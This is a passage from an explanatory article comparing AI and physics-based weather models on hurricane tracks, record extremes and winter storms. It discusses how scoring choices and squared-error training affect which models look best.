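Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's models had by far the lowest (best) scores. AIFS ENS and AIGEFS came next, well ahead of their conventional counterparts, the IFS ensemble and GEFS. The conventional ensembles' track errors were more than double the five-year average. They also forecast landfall a day or more too late, while DeepMind's forecast from three days ahead was within a few hours of the actual time.

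In February, AIFS ENS had also beaten the IFS ensemble from the same starting data. NOAA's pair shows the same pattern here, so bad starting data can't be the main explanation. HurriLab is not a neutral judge, because its founder, Wallace Hogsett, earlier led the work of bringing AI models into the National Hurricane Center (NHC), the NOAA office that issues official hurricane forecasts. But the difference between a landfall in Florida and one in Louisiana is clear however the forecasts are scored.

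The NHC also acted on the AI forecasts. On the morning of 7 October it moved its predicted track east and issued coastal watches, although its track still lay west of DeepMind's. EconoTimes reports that when the NHC issued warnings that night, it continued to give more weight to DeepMind's model and to HCCA, a blend of models that corrects for their known biases. DeepMind's model had scored well that season and its forecast was similar to HCCA's, unlike the GFS, which New York's forecasters had discounted in February.

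### The record over two hurricane seasons

DeepMind's good reputation dates from 2025. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks DeepMind's model first for track in that year's Atlantic season, the NHC's official forecast second and HCCA third. The ranking uses skill, which compares a forecast with a simple baseline derived from past storms and the storm's current motion:

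$$S = 1 - \frac{e}{e_0},$$

where $e$ is the forecast's average error and $e_0$ the baseline's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative value means that the baseline would have done better. DeepMind's lead over the official forecast was small at 12 to 72 hours, according to the NHC's own verification, which EconoTimes cites. That comparison leaves out the season's first two storms because the model was not yet available.

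DeepMind's lead was larger in 2026. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled forecast errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

That figure includes no Atlantic hurricanes. The Atlantic's first hurricane of the year formed on 7 October, later than in any other year of the satellite era, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms for the season, but only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had twenty named storms and ten hurricanes, so most of the evidence for 2026 probably comes from there.

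The AI models did less well on intensity. Lowry found DeepMind's model about as accurate as the official forecast in early September, and HCCA more accurate than both. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the center's blended forecast had predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's had. AIFS did far worse. Its tracks in 2025 were comparable to DeepMind's, but it forecast storms so much too weak that its skill on intensity was essentially negative. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single AIFS forecast, so the AIFS ensemble kept its bias through the season.

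A model with low average error can still change its forecast sharply from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than its nearest competitor, but its early runs jumped around far more than the official forecast did, Lowry writes. The NHC changes its forecast track gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. In February, the GFS's snow totals for Philadelphia also jumped around between runs.

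### Why a hurricane is a different test

Five days before landfall, a typical hurricane already exists at sea. Satellites and aircraft have found its centre, the analysis includes it, and the model mainly has to calculate where the surrounding winds will carry it. Those winds form patterns hundreds or thousands of miles across, which AI models forecast well. A run from 17 February had to forecast the formation of the blizzard's low as well as its position.

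A hurricane track score measures how far the forecast centre was from the real one, regardless of the storm's strength, so AIFS could rank near the top on track with storms that were far too weak. New York's snowfall in February depended on the low's track, but also on how fast it deepened and where narrow snow bands formed. DeepMind's success with tracks is therefore good evidence about how AI models handle large-scale winds, but much weaker evidence about how they forecast snowfall.

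Isaias came with less warning than most hurricanes. It was still a tropical storm on the morning of 7 October and reached Florida two and a half days later. This makes forecasting it somewhat more like forecasting a nor'easter, and it makes DeepMind's accurate prediction of the landfall time, three days ahead, more impressive.

Hurricane forecasts are also easier to score in large numbers. The NHC issues one every six hours, or about twenty for a storm that lasts five days, and verifies them against an agreed track.

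### Cases chosen after the event

Most of the winter storms lack such a record. Someone picked each storm, and when they picked it affects how much the result can prove.

| Case | Who judged | When they chose it | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Coast snow, January 2025 | Moldovan and colleagues | After the storm | AIFS over the IFS, 10 days ahead |
| New England, 18–19 January 2026 | wxsniss and other hobbyists | Two days before | AI models, 2–5 days ahead |
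| Carolina coastal low, 30 January–2 February 2026 | NASA | Published afterwards | GenCast accurate, no rival tested |
| Southern California rain, December 2026 | The Spread | The day it began | AIFS, 1–6 days ahead |
| Isaias, October 2026 | HurriLab | After the storm | DeepMind's model on track |

Suppose an AI model is worse than its conventional rival and wins only 40% of storms. Over twenty independent storms, its chance of winning at least three is

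$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{20-k} \approx 0.996.$$

The model's developers would almost certainly have three successes to write about, and they could describe each one accurately. A journalist looking for AI's failures could find examples in the same way. Readers therefore need to see both the successes and the failures to judge how often a model succeeds.

The choice of place can affect how accurate a model looks as much as the choice of storm. The Spread's *West Coast, Nov 25–27, 2026* (2026) lists an IFS gust forecast that was 16 mph too low at Hoquiam, Washington, and 19 mph too high at Hillsboro, Oregon. A critic could cite Hoquiam to argue that the model makes storms too weak, or Hillsboro to argue that it makes them too violent.

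A case picked afterwards can still disprove a general claim. The Gulf Coast snowstorm shows that AI models do not always miss unprecedented storms, however many other storms ECMWF left out. Such cases also reveal faults that need an explanation, like the excess rain at Burbank. But the best evidence about which model to trust next time comes from cases that people chose in advance, such as the New England storm, or could not avoid, such as Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane that year.

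## Studies of extreme weather over many events

Choosing cases after the event can mislead even when there are thousands of them. A study that scores forecasts of every record heatwave does not depend on one lucky forecast, but it leaves out false alarms, when a model predicted a record heatwave that did not happen.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a city faces 20 possible snowstorms over several winters, and five become blizzards. An invented model called Bold forecasts a blizzard 15 times, and another called Cautious does so five times.

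| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (blizzard forecast, blizzard came) | 5 | 4 |
| Misses (blizzard came without a forecast) | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
| No blizzard forecast, none came | 5 | 14 |

Over all 20 storms, Cautious was right 18 times and Bold 10 times. A reviewer who looks only at the five blizzards will prefer Bold, which got all of them right. That perfect score required no skill, because a model that forecast a blizzard for every storm would have matched it.

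Bold could still be the better guide for someone who loses a lot in an unforecast blizzard. If each false alarm causes a loss of 1 and each miss causes a loss of $m$, Bold's losses total 10 and Cautious's total $1 + m$, so Bold is better when a miss causes more than nine times the loss of a false alarm. Nobody can make this comparison from a list of blizzards alone, because the list leaves out the false alarms.

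Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, gave the problem its name. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, they wrote, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable one:

$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

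The best possible forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts it exactly. An "extremist" also knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5. Over all cases, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

This happens because the unpredictable part usually contributes a lot to an extreme outcome. When the outcome is 2, $\mu$ averages 0.67, so the best forecast is about 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is about 1.17 too high.

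Every assessment of the February blizzard forecasts is based on a storm that happened. The GFS did well in most of them, despite false alarms such as its forecast that same week of three feet of snow in Washington. Its success in New York therefore can't show how often a blizzard follows when the GFS forecasts one.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The best-known large study to favour conventional models is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026). They compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution IFS forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that also produce a single forecast. They defined a record as any temperature or wind speed beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid point and time separately, they found 162,751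 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020.

Over the whole year's weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less with that margin. The ranking was the same in 2018.

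Measuring errors only on records that occurred can favor a model that forecasts extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this with a test limited to cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This test excludes every false alarm that HRES alone produced, so it only partly addresses the problem.

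Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall curves better test whether HRES did better only because it forecast records more often. Precision is the share of forecast records that happened, and recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast. Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up and down to see how precision changed with recall. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, so forecasting records more often doesn't fully explain its advantage.

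Sebastian Engelke, a member of the team, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### One set of forecasts, three rankings

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a conclusion depends on the score. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the records study, was also on this team. They used forecasts for 2022 from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, all started from ECMWF's analysis and compared with it. They defined a record as the earlier study did.

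The first of their scores, the outcome-weighted squared error, is the usual squared error $(x-y)^2$ between forecast $x$ and outcome $y$, counted only when the outcome is extreme. Zhang and colleagues had used the square root of the same measure. A second score, the threshold-weighted squared error, counts every case but responds only to what happens above a threshold $t$:

$$s_t(x,y) = (y-t)_+^2 - (x-t)_+^2 - 2(y-x)(x-t)_+ ,$$

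where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise.

For example, suppose the threshold is 12 inches of snow, and a model forecasts 10 inches but 14 fall. The penalty for this miss is 16 points under the outcome-weighted score and 4 under the threshold-weighted score. If the model forecasts 14 inches and only 10 fall, the outcome-weighted score excludes the case, but the threshold-weighted penalty for this false alarm is 12 points, three times the penalty for the miss.

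HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind records on the outcome-weighted score. On the threshold-weighted score, it was the worst of the four models at longer lead times, and Aurora was usually best. No model was consistently best on a third score, which is calculated after correcting each model's systematic errors.

Biegert and colleagues explained the reversal by counting misses and false alarms over all lead times:

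| Records | Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

On heat, HRES behaved somewhat like Bold and Aurora like Cautious, and the better choice depends on how much harm a miss does. GraphCast's wind forecasts are harder to justify, because GraphCast missed more wind records than HRES and a larger share of the records it did forecast were false alarms.

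The team also separated how informative each model was from how well calibrated it was. A forecast is informative if higher values tend to come before worse weather, even when all the values are too low. For example, a model might forecast 8 inches before every 16-inch snowfall and 2 inches before every 4-inch one. A forecaster who knew this could correct the forecasts by doubling them. The four models were similarly informative about records, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat behind, and most of the differences in the threshold-weighted score came from calibration. These results are hard to reconcile with HRES's better precision and recall in the earlier study, but that study covered different years and used different truth data for each of the two models in its main curves.

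### Scoring the information in a forecast

The correcting score comes from a study published in June, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. It replaces each single forecast with a range of probabilities based on what followed similar forecasts from the same model at the same place. The only constraint is that a higher forecast can't lead to a lower range. The score then compares these probabilities with the outcome, but only above the threshold:

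$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y) = \int_t^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2 \, dz .$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no more than $z$, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was no more than $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of likely heavy snow gets a worse score if none falls, so the score doesn't reward always predicting heavy snow. Biegert and colleagues call the score the threshold-weighted potential CRPS because it measures how good a model's forecasts could be after correction.

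One study evaluated HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecasts for 2020 against ERA5. On monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time for all the variables tested (pressure, temperature, wind and 24-hour precipitation). Its advantage on precipitation was largest in the first few days. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi was the best model in 28% of cases, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%.

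A forecaster cannot fully achieve the AI models' potential, because Biegert and colleagues derived the corrections from the same forecasts they scored. In a more realistic test, they used 2018 and 2019 data to correct Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts for 2020, and the two models' ranking mostly stayed the same. Even so, a raw AIGFS snowfall map on 19 February would have shown amounts without these corrections.

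### Ensembles and record heat

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing single runs of AI and conventional models is a mistake. An AI model trained to minimize squared error predicts roughly the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome, and an average is almost always less extreme. They therefore compared the conventional IFS ensemble with two ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast). They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

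The Brier score measures the error in each ensemble's probability of a heat record. It is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the record occurred and 0 otherwise. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. National weather services usually correct the IFS's known biases before using it. A simple correction of this kind improved the IFS's score by 14%, but the score was still worse than those of both AI ensembles.

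Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the uncorrected IFS ensemble had forecast, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every IFS member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

Those figures come from comparing the forecasts with ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 2's advantage on records fell to 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours when the forecasts were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. All the forecasts started at midnight UTC, so it was night over most of the world's land at 72 hours and day at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still hotter than the forecast from every member of WeatherNext 2. The station results are the most convincing part of the study because the developers didn't train either AI model directly on these measurements.

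Physics World (2026) reported that the Geneva and Karlsruhe researchers behind the records study were testing probabilistic AI models and suspected that these would have similar trouble going beyond their training data. Wessel and colleagues don't rule this out, but they show that any such trouble did not make the AI ensembles worse than the IFS ensemble at forecasting record heat. ECMWF has since given the IFS ensemble a finer grid, so the gap between the two may be smaller now.

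Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, made 50-member ensembles from three single-forecast AI models, including GraphCast and FuXi, by disturbing the starting data in four different ways. All of these ensembles were less skilful than the IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS, which ECMWF trained to produce an ensemble. The choice of model mattered more than how they disturbed the data. NOAA's AIGEFS also combines runs of a GraphCast-type model, but it varies the network's weights as well as the starting data.

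### Why the studies disagree

The four studies of records differ in several ways besides the score:

| Study | AI forecasts | Truth data | Extremes | Better forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single runs | Mainly ERA5 for AI, ECMWF analysis for HRES | Heat, cold and wind records | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues, June | Single runs, corrected | Mainly ERA5 | High and low percentiles and records, including precipitation | Mostly AI |
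| Biegert and colleagues, October | Single runs | ECMWF analysis | Heat, cold and wind records | Depends on the score |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensembles | ECMWF analysis, ERA5 and stations | High percentiles and records of heat | Mostly AI |

The choice of truth data changes which events a study includes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The ranking of models in their study also changed with the truth data. When scored against ERA5, the IFS ensemble beat both AI ensembles on the Brier score for records at midnight UTC. By contrast, an older GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS in 2020 when scored against ERA5, but came last against the operational analysis.

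AI models tend to score best when their forecasts are compared with the data they were trained on. A study can avoid much of this advantage by comparing forecasts with direct measurements, which for a blizzard are snow reports and gauge readings.

The use of different truth data for different models can't fully explain HRES's success in the first study, because HRES still performed best when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with ECMWF's analysis as the truth for every model.

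The definition of "extreme" also matters. Biegert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori in which AI models slightly outperformed conventional ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Such events occur on about one day in 20, whereas in a stable climate a July would beat the previous 39 only about once in 40 years. But in their June study, Biegert and colleagues found that the models' ranking hardly changed as they raised the threshold from ordinary weather to records. In that study, the choice of score seems to have mattered more than the event's rarity.

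The February blizzard itself counts as a record in Providence but not in New York.

There is also less evidence than the huge number of records suggests, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points for several days, and a model that misses it will be wrong at most of them. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking when they kept only the largest record at each grid point in each month. That selection reduces repetition over time but still counts neighbouring points separately.

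The age of the AI models matters too. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi date from 2023, while WeatherNext 2 is a newer model trained to produce probabilities. AIGFS is based on GraphCast and in February probably still relied on squared-error training, so the study by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to it than WeatherNext 2's success with heat. Despite that success, WeatherNext 2's 20 February forecast for New York had far too little snow.

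### A benchmark that includes near misses

One remedy for the forecaster's dilemma is to test models on days when a disaster could have happened but didn't. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) include such "marginal" events for heatwaves, freezes and outbreaks of severe thunderstorms in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a public set of cases from 2020 to 2024. The set also covers tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air). Where possible, the team compares forecasts with weather station readings and storm reports.

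Results vary by hazard. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time, and none beat HRES on the low temperatures. In freezes, every model had trouble forecasting the lowest temperatures far ahead. The AI models forecast the outlines of atmospheric rivers better than HRES in almost every comparison.

On severe thunderstorm days, the AI models outlined the area at risk better than HRES did, but on the marginal days they generally forecast too much risk. AI models therefore do not underestimate all extremes the way they underestimated record heat and wind.

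McGovern and colleagues list blizzards and ice storms among the hazards they hope to add.

### Tropical cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that had reached hurricane strength. They turned the positions forecast by each ensemble's members into a probability map and scored the probability at the storm's actual position. They could score 41 storms from 2025 this way. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the IFS ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so on 78%.

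The AI models' peak winds were still too weak at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ensemble's were within about 10% of the reference. FGN's forecasts also put the strongest winds in the right places more often, so its errors in location and intensity were largely separate. The spread of FGN's ensemble members did not match the real uncertainty well.

These results again cover only cyclones that formed. Chalumeau and colleagues write that judging forecasts of whether a cyclone will form would also require cases in which none did, which they left out. The location score also uses only the members in which their software found the storm. In 2025, the software found the storm in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the IFS ensemble's. An ensemble could therefore score well on location even if the software found no storm in many of its members, as long as the others placed it accurately.

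### Winter storms at middle latitudes

*Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) is the large study most relevant to the blizzard. The researchers tracked 1,008 low-pressure storms from October 2023 to March 2024, most of them over the North Atlantic and North Pacific. They compared ten-day forecasts from the IFS and seven AI models, including AIFS and GraphCast.

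The AI models forecast the storms' tracks about as accurately as the IFS but made the storms too weak. Their central pressures were more than 5 hectopascals too high ten days ahead, and their peak winds were too low even at short range. The IFS had no such bias. Part of its advantage in the first day may come from better starting data, because Dacre and colleagues started the AI models from ERA5 and the IFS from ECMWF's finer analysis.

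They also found that the IFS forecast 70% of the storms that occurred, and that 44% of the storms it forecast were false alarms. For AIFS the figures were 71% and 43%. ECMWF's two models were therefore almost equally good at predicting whether a storm would exist. This gives no reason to expect that AIFS ENS would place February's low correctly so much more often than the IFS ensemble did.

But this study doesn't test the most difficult part of the February forecast, because it counts only storms that were already present at the start of a run or formed within the next three days. The blizzard's surface low formed early on Sunday 22 February, so the study would have excluded runs from before about Thursday the 19th, including the good AIFS run of the 17th.

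Yu, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast biases of extratropical cyclones classified by their diabatic heating intensity*, compared the IFS with AIFS on storms over the winter oceans in 2023–24. They used the IFS version that ECMWF ran during the blizzard and a close relative of the February AIFS version. They examined only 12-hour forecasts, to isolate errors that appear early in a forecast.

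The researchers sorted the storms by how much their rising air was heated, largely by condensing water vapour, because this heating helps a storm deepen. Both models had larger errors for storms with strong heating. In the North Atlantic, these storms cluster along the warm currents. The February low was probably one of them, because it formed and deepened near the Gulf Stream.

AIFS had a smaller average pressure error than the IFS but a larger wind error, and its winds near the storm's centre were too weak. Much of its advantage on pressure arose because its errors partly cancelled in the average, while the IFS tended to be wrong in the same direction each time. The typical size of the pressure error was only slightly smaller for AIFS. AIFS also had trouble with sharp boundaries between moist and dry air. That could matter in a nor'easter, where the snow may stop within a few dozen miles,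 but Yu and colleagues did not evaluate precipitation forecasts.

*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* (Afargan-Gerstman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study of three storms that hit Britain in February 2020. It also found that AI models did better on pressure than on wind.

### Rain and snow

None of these studies scored snowfall, and only two scored precipitation. Almeida and colleagues found that AI models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. In the June study by Biegert and colleagues, GraphCast's corrected precipitation forecasts beat those of HRES.

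Both studies used ERA5 as the truth, but its precipitation data are weak evidence of what fell. McGovern and colleagues note that ERA5 does not take in radar measurements of precipitation directly and often differs a lot from rain gauge readings. Zhang and colleagues left precipitation out because of ERA5's regional errors. The AI models were also trained on ERA5 precipitation, so they may have reproduced some of its errors and scored better as a result. Correcting every model toward ERA5 removes part of that advantage.

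One practical reason for the lack of snow studies is that major snowstorms are rare. A city like New York may get only one in several years, and Wessel and colleagues warn that rare events such as extreme precipitation may give too few cases for this kind of statistical test. Temperature, by contrast, varies smoothly and has a value at every grid point and every hour, so a single year provides hundreds of thousands of records.

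The June study also averaged all its forecasts onto a 1.5-degree grid. At New York's latitude, each box is about 100 miles north to south and 80 miles east to west. A shift in the storm's track large enough to turn two feet of snow into flurries could be smaller than one box.

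## Why training for low average error can weaken a forecast storm

In many of these studies, AI models placed storms well but made them too weak. One likely reason is the error measure used in training. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the outcomes that could follow from its starting data, and an average of several possible storms is usually weaker than the actual storm.

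### The best forecast for one city

Suppose that three days ahead, the starting data fit two outcomes for a city. There is a 30% chance that a storm brings 40 millimetres of liquid equivalent, or about 16 inches of snow at a ten-to-one snow-to-liquid ratio, and a 70% chance that it stays out to sea and the city gets 2 millimetres. The network has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same number.

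For a forecast $f$ and an outcome $Y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f-Y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \bigl(f-\mathbb{E}\,Y\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term, the variance of the outcomes, is the same for every forecast. The second term is zero only if the forecast equals the average outcome, which here is $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 2 = 13.4$ millimetres. The expected squared error is then about 303, compared with 433 for a forecast of 2 millimetres and 1,011 for a forecast of 40.

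By this measure the best forecast is about five inches of snow, an amount that neither outcome produces. It is far too low when the storm hits and too high when it misses. These errors cancel over many similar situations, so the forecast is unbiased on average, but anyone who checks it only after blizzards will find it much too low every time.

Weighting some variables more than others doesn't change this. Moldovan and colleagues list a weight of 0.025 for snowfall in AIFS's training, compared with 12 for the height of pressure surfaces. Snowfall errors therefore have little influence on what the network learns, but the snowfall forecast with the lowest expected error is still the average.

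Ten networks that learned this target perfectly would all forecast 13.4 millimetres, and all would be 26.6 millimetres too low when the storm hit. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, when they ran ten AI models from the same ERA5 data on 30 dates. The models had about half of their error in common on day one and about 60% on day five. Some of this overlap probably comes from the shared starting data, and a few of the ten had other training targets. Even so, several AI models that agree on a modest storm are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

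### The double penalty

The same arithmetic applies when a storm is certain to hit but could hit in more than one place. For example, a storm might be equally likely to drop 40 millimetres on the northern or the southern of two neighbouring stretches of coast, leaving the other dry. A sharp forecast that puts the storm in the north is perfect half the time. The other half, it has a squared error of 1,600 on each stretch, or 3,200 in total. Its total error therefore averages 1,600, the same as for a forecast of no storm at all. A blurred forecast of 20 millimetres on both stretches always has a total error of 800.

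Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The sharp forecast had the right amount of snow in a storm of the right size, but it scored no better than a forecast with no storm. The blurred forecast had the right total amount of water, but spread so thinly that no one reading it would have expected a blizzard.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring is best. Take a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

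$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho ,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an error of 1, no better than always forecasting normal conditions. A forecast with half the real variability has an error of 0.75.

The correlation falls with lead time because small errors in the starting data grow. Garg and colleagues estimate that the fastest-growing errors double in roughly a day and a half to two days. The correlation also falls sooner for small features than for large ones, so a network trained on squared error keeps the broad jet-stream pattern but flattens the detail within it. Subich and colleagues saw this flattening while training a coarse version of GraphCast. The network quickly weakened temperature features about 400 kilometres across to match how well it could predict them, then restored part of their strength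 as its predictions improved.

Training on longer sequences adds to the smoothing, because it also penalises errors two and three days ahead, when more outcomes are possible. ECMWF used 72-hour sequences for AIFS. In the NOAA work that led to AIGFS, Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, started from a GraphCast already trained on 12 six-hour steps and extended this to 14, or 84 hours, to improve longer-range forecasts.

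### Changing only the error measure

The best evidence that the error measure causes the blurring comes from an experiment in which Subich and colleagues kept GraphCast's design and replaced its squared error. They first split the squared error by the size of weather features:

$$\sum_k \Bigl[\bigl(\sqrt{P_k}-\sqrt{Q_k}\bigr)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_k Q_k}\,(1-C_k)\Bigr].$$

Here $P_k$ is the strength of features of size $k$ in the forecast, $Q_k$ is their real strength, and $C_k$ measures how well the two patterns line up. When the patterns don't line up, a network can shrink the second part by making $P_k$ small, which blurs the forecast. Subich and colleagues replaced $\sqrt{P_k Q_k}$ with the larger of $P_k$ and $Q_k$, so weakening a feature no longer reduces the penalty for putting it in the wrong place.

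They trained the existing network further with this measure, which took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor. In its five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of the energy in features with a wavelength of 1,250 kilometres, and more in smaller ones. Retraining largely removed this loss. The new version stayed realistic down to about 160 kilometres, below which it produced too much detail rather than too little, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

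The original network made tropical cyclones between June and September 2022 too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The retrained version's storms were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analysis, which are themselves somewhat too weak. Both versions had equivalent errors in storm position. Five days ahead, both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its real location, but the original made it unrealistically weak. The original's forecast from three and a half days ahead also made Winter Storm Eunice, which struck Britain in February 2022, too weak.

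In July 2026, NOAA adopted a measure of the same general type for AIGFS. The National Weather Service calls it a "spherical harmonic loss function" in its notice, which means that it compares weather patterns by size instead of point by point.

Sharper forecasts don't necessarily score better, because the double penalty also applies when forecasting centres assess finished forecasts. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the May 2026 upgrade made the single AIFS forecast partly less smooth, but that its greater realism did not lead directly to better verification scores.

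### Training a network to produce an ensemble

Another solution is to stop asking for one number. A network can produce many forecasts, each a plausible sharp outcome, if its developers score the whole set. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'| .$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two members picked at random from the ensemble, and $y$ is what happened. This is the same calculation as HurriLab's score for Isaias, applied to one quantity such as snowfall instead of a position on a map. It starts with a penalty for distance from the outcome and subtracts a reduction for differences between members. If every member is the same, the reduction is zero and the score is the full error. If the members are scattered more widely than the real possibilities, the penalty grows by more than the reduction. On average,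 the score is lowest when the members vary in the same way as the outcomes do.

The city from earlier shows the difference. Its expected errors, calculated from the two possible outcomes, are:

| Forecast | Squared error (of the mean, for ensembles) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 433 | 11.4 |
| 13.4 mm | 303 | 16.0 |
| 40 mm | 1,011 | 26.6 |
| Ensemble, 30% of members at 40 mm and 70% at 2 mm | 303 | 8.0 |
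| Ensemble, half at 40 mm and half at 2 mm | 361 | 9.5 |

The ensemble with the correct odds and a flat forecast of 13.4 millimetres get the same squared-error score. The ensemble's CRPS, where lower is better, is half that of the flat forecast. The flat forecast also has a worse CRPS than a forecast of 2 millimetres, because for a single number CRPS is the absolute error, which favours the more likely outcome.

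ECMWF used this approach for its AI ensemble. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe running several copies of one network from the same starting weather, with different random noise fed into each copy's inner layers. Training adjusts the shared weights to lower the group's CRPS, so the network learns to turn noise into realistic differences between forecasts. At 0.25-degree resolution, they used only two copies at a time to save computing. If one copy is exactly right, a version of CRPS corrected for small ensembles doesn't penalize the other, whatever it forecasts. They therefore trained on a blend of 95% the corrected version and 5% the ordinary one.

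Maps from Lang and colleagues show that winds about a mile up lose fine detail between day one and day ten in the AIFS trained on squared error. Members of the CRPS-trained ensemble don't visibly blur, and neither does a member of the conventional IFS ensemble.

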